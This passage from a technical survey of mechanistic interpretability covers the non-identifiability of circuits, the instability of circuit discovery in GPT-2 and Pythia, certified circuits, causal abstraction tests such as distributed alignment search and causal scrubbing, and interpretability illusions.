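In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely. The circuit in this example is not identifiable from ordinary runs, however many inputs the researcher tries, but it is identifiable once the tests include the interventions. Adding tests can rule out more circuits, but whether it does depends on the tests. For example, if three nodes copied X instead of two, switching off one node at a time could not distinguish a circuit with two of them from a circuit with all three, but switching one on could. In a large network, nobody knows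 in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

### Counting every explanation in a toy network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that a computer could check every candidate circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subnetwork in isolation and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

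They then looked for ways to interpret each of the 85 circuits as a set of logic gates. XOR can be built from gates in several ways, for example as "either input but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". An interpretation had to assign each neuron a gate that fitted its activity on all inputs, but more than one gate can fit the same neuron. If a neuron's activity takes the values 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 on the four inputs, there are three places to draw the line between "0" and "1", and each gives a different gate. On average, a circuit had 536 valid interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

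The median number of interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, even though Méloux and colleagues counted only circuits that left out at least 30% of the network. No network had exactly one interpretation. Preferring sparse circuits still left more than one candidate, and the researchers doubt that a single extra node is a good reason to dismiss a completely different explanation. Training one network on several logic gates at once, up to four, lowered the count, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity.

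These counts may exaggerate the problem for larger models, because a function with only two binary inputs has few cases on which an explanation can fail. But the problem also occurred on a richer task. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

### Networks with a known graph, and networks with none

Another way to test a search is to run it on a network whose graph is known, such as a transformer compiled with the tool from *Tracr* (2023). *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a perfect score on four such transformers. One reverses a list, two sort it in different ways, and one calculates how often a token has occurred. But each transformer does only one task, and the paper counts a part of an attention head as belonging to the true circuit if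 it writes anything substantial to the residual stream. The search therefore only has to separate active parts from inactive ones, which is much easier than finding the parts that perform one task in a network that performs thousands.

*InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers that are somewhat more realistic because their weights come from training. The training pushes the nodes of a known circuit to respond to interventions as the original program would, and all other nodes to have no effect on the output. ACDC found the true circuits in these models much better than Subnetwork Probing, and about as well as EAP-IG. A method that fails on these models is unlikely to work on a full language model, but success is less informative because the training removes the spare routes that make a circuit hard to identify.

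Networks with random weights provide the opposite test, because they have learned nothing that an explanation could describe. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found regions that responded to the emotions in the pictures. The paper recommends running every interpretability method on randomised copies of the network as well. If $B$ is the number of copies, the p-value is

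$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as well as the real network}}{B + 1}.$$

One of its experiments used probes, simple classifiers that try to read a property from a network's internal activity. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than guessing at every layer of the language model BERT, but their results were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from those for 100 randomised copies. Circuit searches can fail in the same way. Conmy and colleagues found that Subnetwork Probing produced subgraphs from scrambled weights. Comparing a network with randomised copies reveals explanations that do not depend on training, but it gives no basis for choosing between explanations that both pass, such as A alone and B alone in the two-path network.

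### Two nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for different circuits for the same task. They used DiscoGP, a method that learns a mask over edges and sets everything outside the circuit to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for using its edges. The search minimised a weighted sum of four penalties: for getting the task wrong, for keeping many edges, for leaving the rest of the model able to do the task, and for overlap with the earlier circuit. The overlap penalty was

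$$\frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} p_e$$

where $E$ is the set of all edges, $R$ the set of edges in the earlier circuit, and $p_e$ a number between 0 and 1 that is high when the mask is likely to keep edge $e$.

On name completion in GPT-2, this method produced one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both scored the right name above the wrong one on every prompt, but they shared only 96 edges, compared with about 46 for two random sets of the same sizes. Eight other tasks gave similar pairs, with shared edges making up between 5% and 11% of the two circuits' combined edges. Even without the penalty, 20 searches from different random starting points had only 20 edges in common, while the average circuit had 987. Chen and colleagues also confirmed that ACDC's circuits depend on the order in which it tests edges.

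The researchers conclude that GPT-2 has many mechanisms for one task, all of them active in normal operation, unlike backup heads that take over only after damage. Their theoretical argument treats the edges' contributions to the final scores as roughly additive. The number of ways to choose 1,000 edges from GPT-2's 32,491 has more than 1,900 digits, which means that many different sets of edges must add up to almost the same total. Small differences between these totals do not matter as long as the correct name still scores highest.

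Their own measurements make it doubtful that the two circuits are independent mechanisms. Removing the first circuit from GPT-2 leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, but accuracy falls to 46%, about chance. In the two-path network, B still produces the right output after A is removed. So either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the second circuit works only when most of the model is switched off. Some evidence suggests that shared edges matter. When Chen and colleagues kept only the edges that repeated searches had in common, as few as 11 edges still gave an accuracy above 90%. Two circuits can therefore share few edges and still both depend on them.

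### Functions that a mask may create

Starting from the 11 edges, Chen and colleagues looked for the smallest set that still did the task. They found three edges that are enough to pick the right name on 86.7% of prompts. These lead from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output.

This route is surprising because head 10.7 is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, which lower the logit of the right name. A likely explanation is that the head behaves differently once the mask removes its query and key inputs. Without these inputs, it cannot distinguish between positions and should attend to all of them equally. It then lowers the logit of every word in the prompt, and it lowers "John" more than "Mary" because "John" appears twice. In the intact model, the head attends mainly to "Mary". If so, the three edges solve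 the task in a way that the intact model does not, and the search would have created this mechanism by deleting other edges.

Part of the variety comes from using a training objective that constrains the circuit too little. Chen and colleagues ran edge pruning on name completion with two objectives. When the circuit only had to choose the right name, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their combined edges. When it had to match GPT-2's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the least similar pair shared 34%.

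However, the intact model seems to depend on the three edges. Removing any one of them from GPT-2 left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' account, in which losing a negative name mover should help. Removing all three from the circuits that Chen and colleagues had already found lowered their average accuracy to 52%. Chen and colleagues also ran new searches with the three edges forbidden. These found no circuit with an accuracy above 80% on a mix of prompts with both name orders, but separate searches for each order succeeded. They take this as evidence that no edge is indispensable. The result may equally mean that the two orders are partly different tasks for the model, which would fit Miller and colleagues' finding that the hand-found circuit does better on one order than on the other.

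### One mechanism behind 75 circuits

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits with different edges also do different things. In their copying task, the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", some unrelated words, and then "A B C", and has to continue with "D". They took the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed control group. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions, with fresh words each time, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

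In all five Pythia models, circuits from the same word-frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. The difference was small but statistically reliable. In the largest model, the average edge overlap was 38.5% within a band and 36.6% between bands. This comparison of edges alone would suggest that Pythia has special circuitry for rare words.

In transfer tests, however, band-specific edges also helped with other bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues started from the core of edges that appeared in all five conditions and added the edges specific to one band. If those edges did something special for rare words, they should have helped much less with common ones. In the largest model, adding them raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the benefit to other bands was 81% to 97% of the benefit to the edges'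 own band.

In the largest model, the strict core had only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. But edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in every model above 70 million parameters. This would be expected if many edges can replace one another. ACDC drops different ones each time, so few appear in every circuit, but most circuits keep enough of them to work.

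As a positive control, to check that these tests can detect more than one mechanism, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten tiny transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of these, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. In those six, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% on average, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

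They also found that earlier studies may have missed how much circuits vary because most circuit studies use source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing edge of each node in the circuit. If a head sends its output to 50 later nodes and the search selects two of those edges, edge-level evaluation keeps only the two, while source-level evaluation keeps all 50. This inflated accuracy by 85 percentage points for the strict core of the largest model, where edge-level accuracy was only 12%, and by 22 points in the smallest model. Source-level evaluation can therefore make an incomplete circuit look nearly perfect, and it hides differences between circuits that contain the same nodes but different edges.

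For copying, a single mechanism with interchangeable edges explains the results better than many mechanisms do. A smaller test on subject–verb agreement suggested the same. It is still unclear whether the model contains several redundant routes or one route with many possible small descriptions. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that finding out would require ablating several of the circuits together. The result also may not apply to name completion, because Chen and colleagues judged their circuits mainly by edges and accuracy, and comparing edges was misleading on the copying task.

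### Circuit discovery as statistical estimation

Some of the disagreement between searches is ordinary sampling error. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* describes the true importance of an edge $e$ as an average over all the prompts that could represent a task,

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x, \tilde{x})}\left[ S(e, x, \tilde{x}) \right],$$

where $S$ is the effect of patching the edge on the prompt $x$ with its value from the corrupted prompt $\tilde{x}$. A search sees only a sample of prompts, so it estimates $\mu_e$ and then keeps the edges with the highest estimates. When many edges lie close to the cut-off, a small change in the sample replaces a large part of the circuit.

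In GPT-2, the exact effect of an edge varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With EAP's gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The paper then resampled the same set of prompts 100 times, with replacement, and ran EAP-IG on each sample. Across three models and three tasks, the overlap between two of the resulting circuits averaged 56%. The overlap was about 79% for newly generated prompts and 80% for paraphrased ones. The paper tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if the overlap under resampling is above 80%.

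The circuits also changed with the settings of the search. For name completion in the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-Instruct, seven settings produced circuits of 3 to 12 edges, all of which disagreed with the model on more than two thirds of the prompts. Differences between such poor circuits are weak evidence about whether the model has several good ones. The task of naming a year later than a given one provides better evidence. Six of its seven circuits had an error of about 20%, but one of those six had only 9% overlap with the most typical circuit. The paper distinguishes instability, which more prompts or better estimates might reduce, from non-identifiability, which would remain with unlimited data.

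### Whether two analysts would file the same explanation

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts using circuits for this purpose would file compatible statements. He combined seven choices an analyst has to make, such as the search objective, the type of ablation and the measure of faithfulness, and took every option from published software. This gave 15,840 analyses of name completion in GPT-2. In 8,279, no circuit met the required threshold. He used a fixed rule to turn the circuit from each of the remaining 7,561 analyses into a short statement about where the behaviour lies and how many components it involves.

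Two randomly chosen analyses led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41% of the total) attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers. The next most common (28%) attributed it to a few components, mainly in late layers. Mahale proposes filing a statement only if a large majority of defensible analyses support it, with 80% as the most lenient threshold. No version of the statements reached 80%. Even if all the analyses used the same measure of faithfulness, the most influential of the seven choices, 59% of pairs would still conflict.

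Most of the 73% conflict rate among pairs of discovered circuits comes from differences in circuit size. Random sets of edges seemed more consistent, with 68% of pairs in conflict, but a random set of 1,000 edges or more touches every component of GPT-2 and so always leads to the same statement. Among circuits of equal size, 27% of the discovered pairs conflicted, compared with 42% of the random ones, so the discovered circuits do carry information about the model. It is debatable whether layers and component counts qualify as "general logic" under the Act, since two analysts could disagree about both and still agree that GPT-2 finds the repeated name and avoids it.

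Mahale also argues against the view that such circuits are one mechanism sampled many ways, since they would then succeed and fail on the same prompts. He measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance given how often each circuit is right, and found a value of 0.015. However, a third of the circuits had only ten edges, and circuits of that size were hardly better than guessing between the two names, so they had little mechanism to share. The largest circuits are a fairer test. They were right on about 95% of prompts, but kappa was still below 0.05, so their few mistakes mostly fell on different prompts. Such circuits are not strictly interchangeable, though they could still share a mechanism and lack different pieces of it. Mahale has tested only one model on one task.

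### Circuits with a stability guarantee

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee against one source of variation, the choice of examples. Its procedure works with any search algorithm.

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability $p_{\text{del}}$.
2. Run the search on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component enters the circuit.
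4. Keep a component if its true rate of inclusion is above a threshold $\tau$ with 99.9% confidence. Reject it if its rate of exclusion is above $\tau$. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

The guarantee is that no combination of up to $r$ additions, deletions or substitutions of examples can reverse a decision to keep or reject a component, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor.$$

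If two datasets differ in $r$ examples, random deletion removes all of these with probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, and the search then runs on the same data in both cases. The inclusion rate can therefore differ between the datasets by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. A rate above $\tau$ stays above one half as long as $\tau - (1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}) \geq 0.5$, and solving for $r$ gives the formula. With $\tau = 0.95$, deleting 60% of the examples protects against one changed example. Deleting 99% protects against 59 but needs a large dataset, because each search uses only one example in a hundred.

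Leaving out unstable components also made the circuits smaller. On name completion in GPT-2, EAP-IG needed 30% of the edges to reach its best accuracy of 100%, and the certified version needed 13%. Anani and colleagues also report large accuracy gains for image classifiers, but these are harder to interpret. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the full network classified 7% of images correctly, ordinary circuits 60% and certified circuits 94%. A circuit that performs so much better than the network does not describe it faithfully. Each circuit was for a single class, such as crocodiles, and was tested only on images of that class, so a circuit that simply favoured the answer "crocodile" would also have scored well.

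The certificate covers changes to the examples, but not changes to the search algorithm, type of ablation or measure of faithfulness. It also doesn't guarantee that the circuit is unique. In the two-path network, a search that always breaks ties in favour of A would return A on almost every sample. The procedure would then certify that A belongs to the circuit and that B does not, although the network uses both.

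## Testing whether a network follows a proposed algorithm

A researcher can write down an algorithm as a small causal graph and then test whether the network implements it, instead of searching the network for a circuit. A positive result is more informative than a circuit because it gives each variable a meaning. However, other algorithms may also fit, and Méloux and colleagues found many valid interpretations even for tiny networks.

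### Matching interventions

The test is based on the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each variable in the algorithm corresponds to some part of the network, and if changing the variable affects the algorithm's output in the same way as the matching change to that part affects the network's output. The theory also applies to systems other than neural networks. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares neural networks with the weather and the economy, which also consist of many small interacting variables, and lists earlier uses of the theory on weather patterns and human brains.

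A blog post by the Stanford AI Lab explains the test with a network that adds three numbers correctly. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, keeps the third separate, and then adds it to the partial sum. The researcher suspects that a hidden neuron, L3, holds the partial sum.

1. Run the algorithm on [1, 3, 5]. The partial sum is 4 and the output is 9.
2. Run it on [4, 5, 6]. The partial sum is 9 and the output is 15.
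3. Run it on [1, 3, 5] again, but replace the partial sum with the 9 from step 2. The output is now 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Make the same replacement in the network. Record the value of L3 on [4, 5, 6], insert it into a run on [1, 3, 5], and check whether the output is 14.

This test is activation patching with a predicted output. If the network outputs 15, L3 probably holds the total of all three numbers. An output of 12 would suggest that L3 holds only the first number, and an output of 9 would suggest that L3 doesn't affect the output for this input. The input that receives the value is called the base, and the one that supplies it is called the source.

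One match is weak evidence, so the test needs many pairs of inputs. Real networks rarely match on all of them, and researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbb{1}\left[ N_{L \leftarrow s}(b) = A_{V \leftarrow s}(b) \right]$$

Here $D$ is a set of pairs of a base input $b$ and a source input $s$. $N_{L \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on $b$ when part $L$ takes the value it has on $s$, and $A_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's output on $b$ when variable $V$ takes the value it has on $s$. A network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still have a low IIA if it computes its answers differently from the algorithm.

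In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied the test to natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Their sentences combined quantifiers and negation, as in "every baker eats no bread". A fine-tuned BERT model labelled 88.5% of test pairs correctly, compared with 46.3% for an LSTM, an older type of network. The proposed algorithm determines how matching phrases in the two sentences relate, then combines these relations step by step. For each variable, the researchers took 1,000 examples, swapped values between all pairs of them, and looked for the largest group in which every swap had the effect the algorithm predicted. They found a sizeable group in BERT for almost all variables, and much smaller groups in the LSTM. They also trained probes to read the relation between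 the object phrases from BERT's activity. The probes succeeded at nearly every location, but the swaps showed that only a few locations held the information in a form that affected the answer.

### Distributed alignment search

The 2021 method assumed that each variable has its own group of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a two-neuron example in which this assumption fails. The network computes "and" for two inputs that are each 0 or 1:

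$$H_1 = x_1 \cos 20^\circ - x_2 \sin 20^\circ, \quad H_2 = x_1 \sin 20^\circ + x_2 \cos 20^\circ, \quad O = H_1 + H_2 - 1.8$$

The network outputs "true" when $O$ is above zero, which happens only for the input [1, 1], where $O$ is 0.08. The proposed algorithm copies the first input to $V_1$ and the second to $V_2$, and outputs "true" if both are 1.

The weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each hidden neuron contains a mixture of both inputs, and $H_1$ alone does not hold $V_1$. A test with [0, 1] as the base and [1, 1] as the source shows this. With $V_1$ from the source, the algorithm outputs "true". With $H_1$ from the source, $H_1$ becomes 0.60 and $H_2$ stays at 0.94, so $O$ is −0.26 and the network outputs "false". Rotating the hidden activity back by 20 degrees gives new coordinates $Y_1 = x_1$ and $Y_2 = x_2$. Swapping $Y_1$ instead of $H_1$ makes $O$ equal to 0.08, and the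 network outputs "true", matching the algorithm.

This error is easy to miss because swapping $H_1$ gives the wrong output on only this one of the 16 possible pairs of base and source. The wrong alignment therefore has an IIA of 94%. A network that always outputs "false" would score 75%, since the algorithm's answer is "false" for 12 of the 16 pairs.

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it:

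1. Choose a layer, and choose how many dimensions $k$ the variable may occupy.
2. Start with a random orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates the layer's activity into new coordinates.
3. Run the network on a base and a source. Rotate both activity vectors, replace the first $k$ coordinates of the base's vector with the source's, rotate the result back, and let the network finish its run.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's output after the matching swap. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch, and leave the network's weights unchanged.
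5. Repeat for many pairs, then compute the IIA.

If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the two activity vectors and $m$ is a mask with 1 in the first $k$ places and 0 elsewhere, step 3 produces

$$h' = R^{\top}\left[ (1-m) \odot R h_b + m \odot R h_s \right],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the entries of two vectors one by one.

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. For an algorithm that first checks each pair for equality, DAS reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer, while the best alignment with individual neurons reached 73%. For an algorithm that instead stores the identity of the first object, IIA stayed near 50%, which is chance.

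Their second experiment returned to language inference, with pairs of sentences that differ in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", but adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of entailment. The algorithm has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. In layer 9 of a fine-tuned BERT model, which has 768 dimensions, DAS found 256 dimensions for each variable, and together these gave an IIA of 100%. The best alignment with individual neurons reached 51%.

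The researchers then trained a second rotation inside the dimensions they had found for entailment. It isolated the identity of a single word with an IIA of up to 98%. The dimensions therefore stored the identities of the two words, not a judgement about them, so the original description of the variable was wrong despite its perfect score. The equality network passed this check, because splitting its variable in the same way did no better than chance. All these figures are the best of three runs, measured on the pairs used for training, so they are somewhat optimistic.

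### Price tags in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. Their version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many dimensions a variable needs. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and told Alpaca to answer "yes" only if the amount fell within the range. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The researchers compared four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly, so ordinary inputs could not distinguish them.

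| Algorithm | What its intermediate variables hold | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | whether the amount is above the lower price | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | the same, and whether it is below the upper price | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | the midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | both prices as one interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

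The two boundary algorithms clearly fit Alpaca better than the other two, and they are compatible, since the second adds a variable to the first. IIA can exceed Alpaca's own accuracy because a swap sometimes puts the model into a state from which it answers correctly. Each figure in the third column is the highest across layers, token positions and three training runs, which raises the scores of all four algorithms.

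The transfer tests are better evidence. An alignment learned on the range from $5.49 to $8.49 had an IIA of about 95% both there and on the range from $2.51 to $5.51. Adding irrelevant text before the prompt, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", lowered the IIA only from 86% to 83%. As a control, Wu and colleagues ran the search on the first layer of an untrained network with the same architecture. The IIA reached up to 69%, little more than the 66% from always giving the most common answer, and fell to zero on every transfer test. A learned rotation can still steer a network that has no relevant mechanism, since the search found dimensions that made the untrained network favour "dog" and "give" over "yes" and "no".

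### Causal scrubbing

Swapping one variable leaves the rest of the network running on the base input, so a part that the hypothesis ignores can still contribute to the answer unnoticed. Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, is a stricter test. It simultaneously makes every replacement that the hypothesis allows, then checks whether the network still performs the task.

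Suppose the hypothesis about the addition network is that L3 holds the partial sum, L1 holds the third number and the remaining neuron, L2, does nothing. On the input [1, 3, 5], causal scrubbing makes three replacements:

- L3 takes its value from another input with a partial sum of 4, such as [2, 2, 9].
- L1 takes its value from another input that ends in 5, such as [7, 8, 5].
- L2 takes its value from any input, such as [6, 1, 9].

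If the hypothesis is right, the output is still 9. Suppose instead that L1 and L2 each carry half of the third number. The earlier experiment, which swapped L3 alone, would still give the predicted 14. Under causal scrubbing, L2 contributes 4.5 instead of 2.5, so the output is 11 instead of 9. Swapping L1 would also reveal the mistake, but only if the researcher thought to test it.

The usual score is the share of the model's performance that remains after the replacements, where 0 is the performance when outputs are matched with random labels and 1 is the performance of the intact model. A high score is informative only if the hypothesis permits many replacements. A hypothesis that permits none always scores 1, because the network runs unchanged.

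### The subspace illusion

DAS judges a direction only by what happens to the output when it is swapped. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can go wrong in a network with three hidden units that simply outputs its input $x$:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third carries $x$ to the output.

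With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, swapping along the direction halfway between the first two units changes the hidden activity from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if the researcher had swapped $x$, though the third unit still holds 1. The disconnected first unit provides the difference between the two inputs, and the dormant second unit lets that difference affect the output.

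The same thing happened in GPT-2's name-completion task. The MLP block of layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads, which signal the position of the repeated name, and the name movers. According to Wang and colleagues, this block contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for the position signal in the block and another in the residual stream just after it. They then measured how much each swap reduced the logit difference. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

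| What they swapped | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activity vector | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Swapping the whole MLP block slightly helped the model, but swapping one direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of this effect disappeared when the disconnected part of the direction was removed, as expected if the direction is an illusion. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test. Such illusions can easily arise in MLP blocks. This one compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its internal activity are disconnected from the output.

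In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition of an illusion. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The three-unit network gives the first objection some support. Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that rotating the network's hidden layer turns the "illusory" direction into the one that carries $x$, so the distinction there depends on the choice of coordinates. They answer that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the activity of separate components, such as the MLP block and the residual stream. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS and co-wrote the reply, is also an author of the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues,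 2024).

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) revisits the dispute by comparing each learned swap with a swap of the whole state at the same place. By this standard, even the direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine has an inflated effect, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole state. The paper also notes that a learned swap never changes the activity by more than the distance between the two natural states, so checking for abnormally large activity will not expose an illusion. An effect larger than that of the whole component is a useful warning sign but not proof, because the component may contain two real signals that normally cancel out, and a swap along one direction would separate them. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely to occur in as many MLP blocks as their results would require.

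### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

DAS only allows rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map, which translates the network's activity into the algorithm's variables, can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

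- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input produces a distinct internal state, a flexible enough map can recover the input from that state and compute the algorithm's variables. After a swap, the map can produce a state that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires. The map is then running the algorithm itself, so the match provides almost no information about the network.

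In practice, the result also held for networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues used invertible neural networks as maps to test whether Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters followed a name-completion algorithm with one variable, the order of the names. The maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was almost perfect from the first step to the last. Rotations did nearly as well only at the end of training, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy. The dilemma in the paper's title is that a rotation may miss a variable that the network stores in a non-linear way, but a more flexible map may find a variable that isn't there.

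One partial answer is to test maps on new material. The flexible maps failed on prompts with names absent from training but not on new prompts with familiar names, so the material has to differ substantially, as in the transfer tests on Alpaca. Another partial answer is to allow only rotations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store some this way.

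Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some of them link causally unrelated features that together imitate the proposed variable. On harder tasks, plain rotations found no meaningful variables, and more flexible maps raised the risk of false ones. One such map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to think the variable is stored linearly, but they have no general rule for how much flexibility to allow.

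### Algorithms that hold on some inputs

An IIA of 70% can mean that the algorithm is right for most inputs or that it is misleading for all of them. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, encountered this ambiguity in a GPT-2 small model they had fine-tuned to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, DAS could locate each number separately, and in layer 11 it could locate only the total. In the layers between, algorithms that first add two of the numbers had intermediate IIA.

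Their solution is to let different algorithms cover different inputs. A greedy search gives each algorithm the largest set of inputs on which it reaches a chosen IIA. The remaining inputs go to a trivial algorithm that computes the answer in one step, which is always correct but explains nothing. The strength of the combined explanation is the share of inputs that don't need the trivial algorithm. In one comparison on a logic task with 64 possible inputs, no single algorithm covered more than half of them at an IIA of 100%, while a combination covered 75%. In another comparison, a combination covered 88%. We should expect some gain, because a combination can fit more patterns than its parts, and the search chose the inputs using the same swaps that produce the score.

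Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, added a check on new inputs. They link two inputs if swaps in both directions match the algorithm, look for a large group in which at least 98% of the possible links exist, and then train a classifier to predict whether new inputs belong to it. In one experiment, Gemma-2-2B was given ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and asked who filled a cup. The hypothesis was that the model uses the relevant statement's position to find the answer. Only 24% of input pairs matched, but the group that did match consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last. On new inputs assigned to the group, the IIA was 90% with a classifier that used the statement's position and 98% with one that used sparse autoencoder features.

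Such groups can be misleading. In Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues examined dimensions that were supposed to hold the language spoken in a city. The overall IIA was 14.3%, but it was about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking cities. A swap between two cities that share a language should leave the language unchanged, so these high scores are not evidence that the dimensions hold the language, and Li and colleagues treat the alignment as a failure. The 2021 study of language inference excluded groups in which no swap changes the answer.

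A group of matching inputs can also show what the hypothesis lacks. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to compute "(P and Q) or R" and began with a hypothesis that contained only the final answer. At an early position, this answer had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.78, and the matching inputs were mostly those where "P and Q" was false. The answer equals R on those inputs, which suggested that the position held only R. When they added "P and Q" as a variable and repeated the procedure, they recovered the whole formula and could rule out the equivalent "(P or R) and (Q or R)" as the model's method.

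### Training a network to follow an algorithm

Interchange intervention training turns the test into a training method. The researcher chooses which part of the network should hold which variable, then trains the network until swaps have the predicted effect. The addition network would learn to output 9 on [1, 3, 5], as in ordinary training, and 14 on the same input when L3 takes its value from a run on [4, 5, 6]. Because the training signal passes back through both runs, the network learns to store the partial sum in L3 and to read it from there.

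Interchange training does not necessarily make a network perform worse. The Stanford AI Lab describes adding it to distillation, where a small language model learns to imitate a large one. The large model took the place of the algorithm, and the training matched parts of the small model to parts of the large one. The small model predicted text better and scored higher on tests of language understanding than it did with standard distillation.

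Researchers cannot use the method to find out how an existing model works, and they need a suitable causal model before training begins. The method controls only the parts of the network that they have assigned to variables in the causal model. Other parts can still influence the output unless training penalises this, as it did for the *InterpBench* transformers.

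## Cutting twelve connections to reduce toxic text

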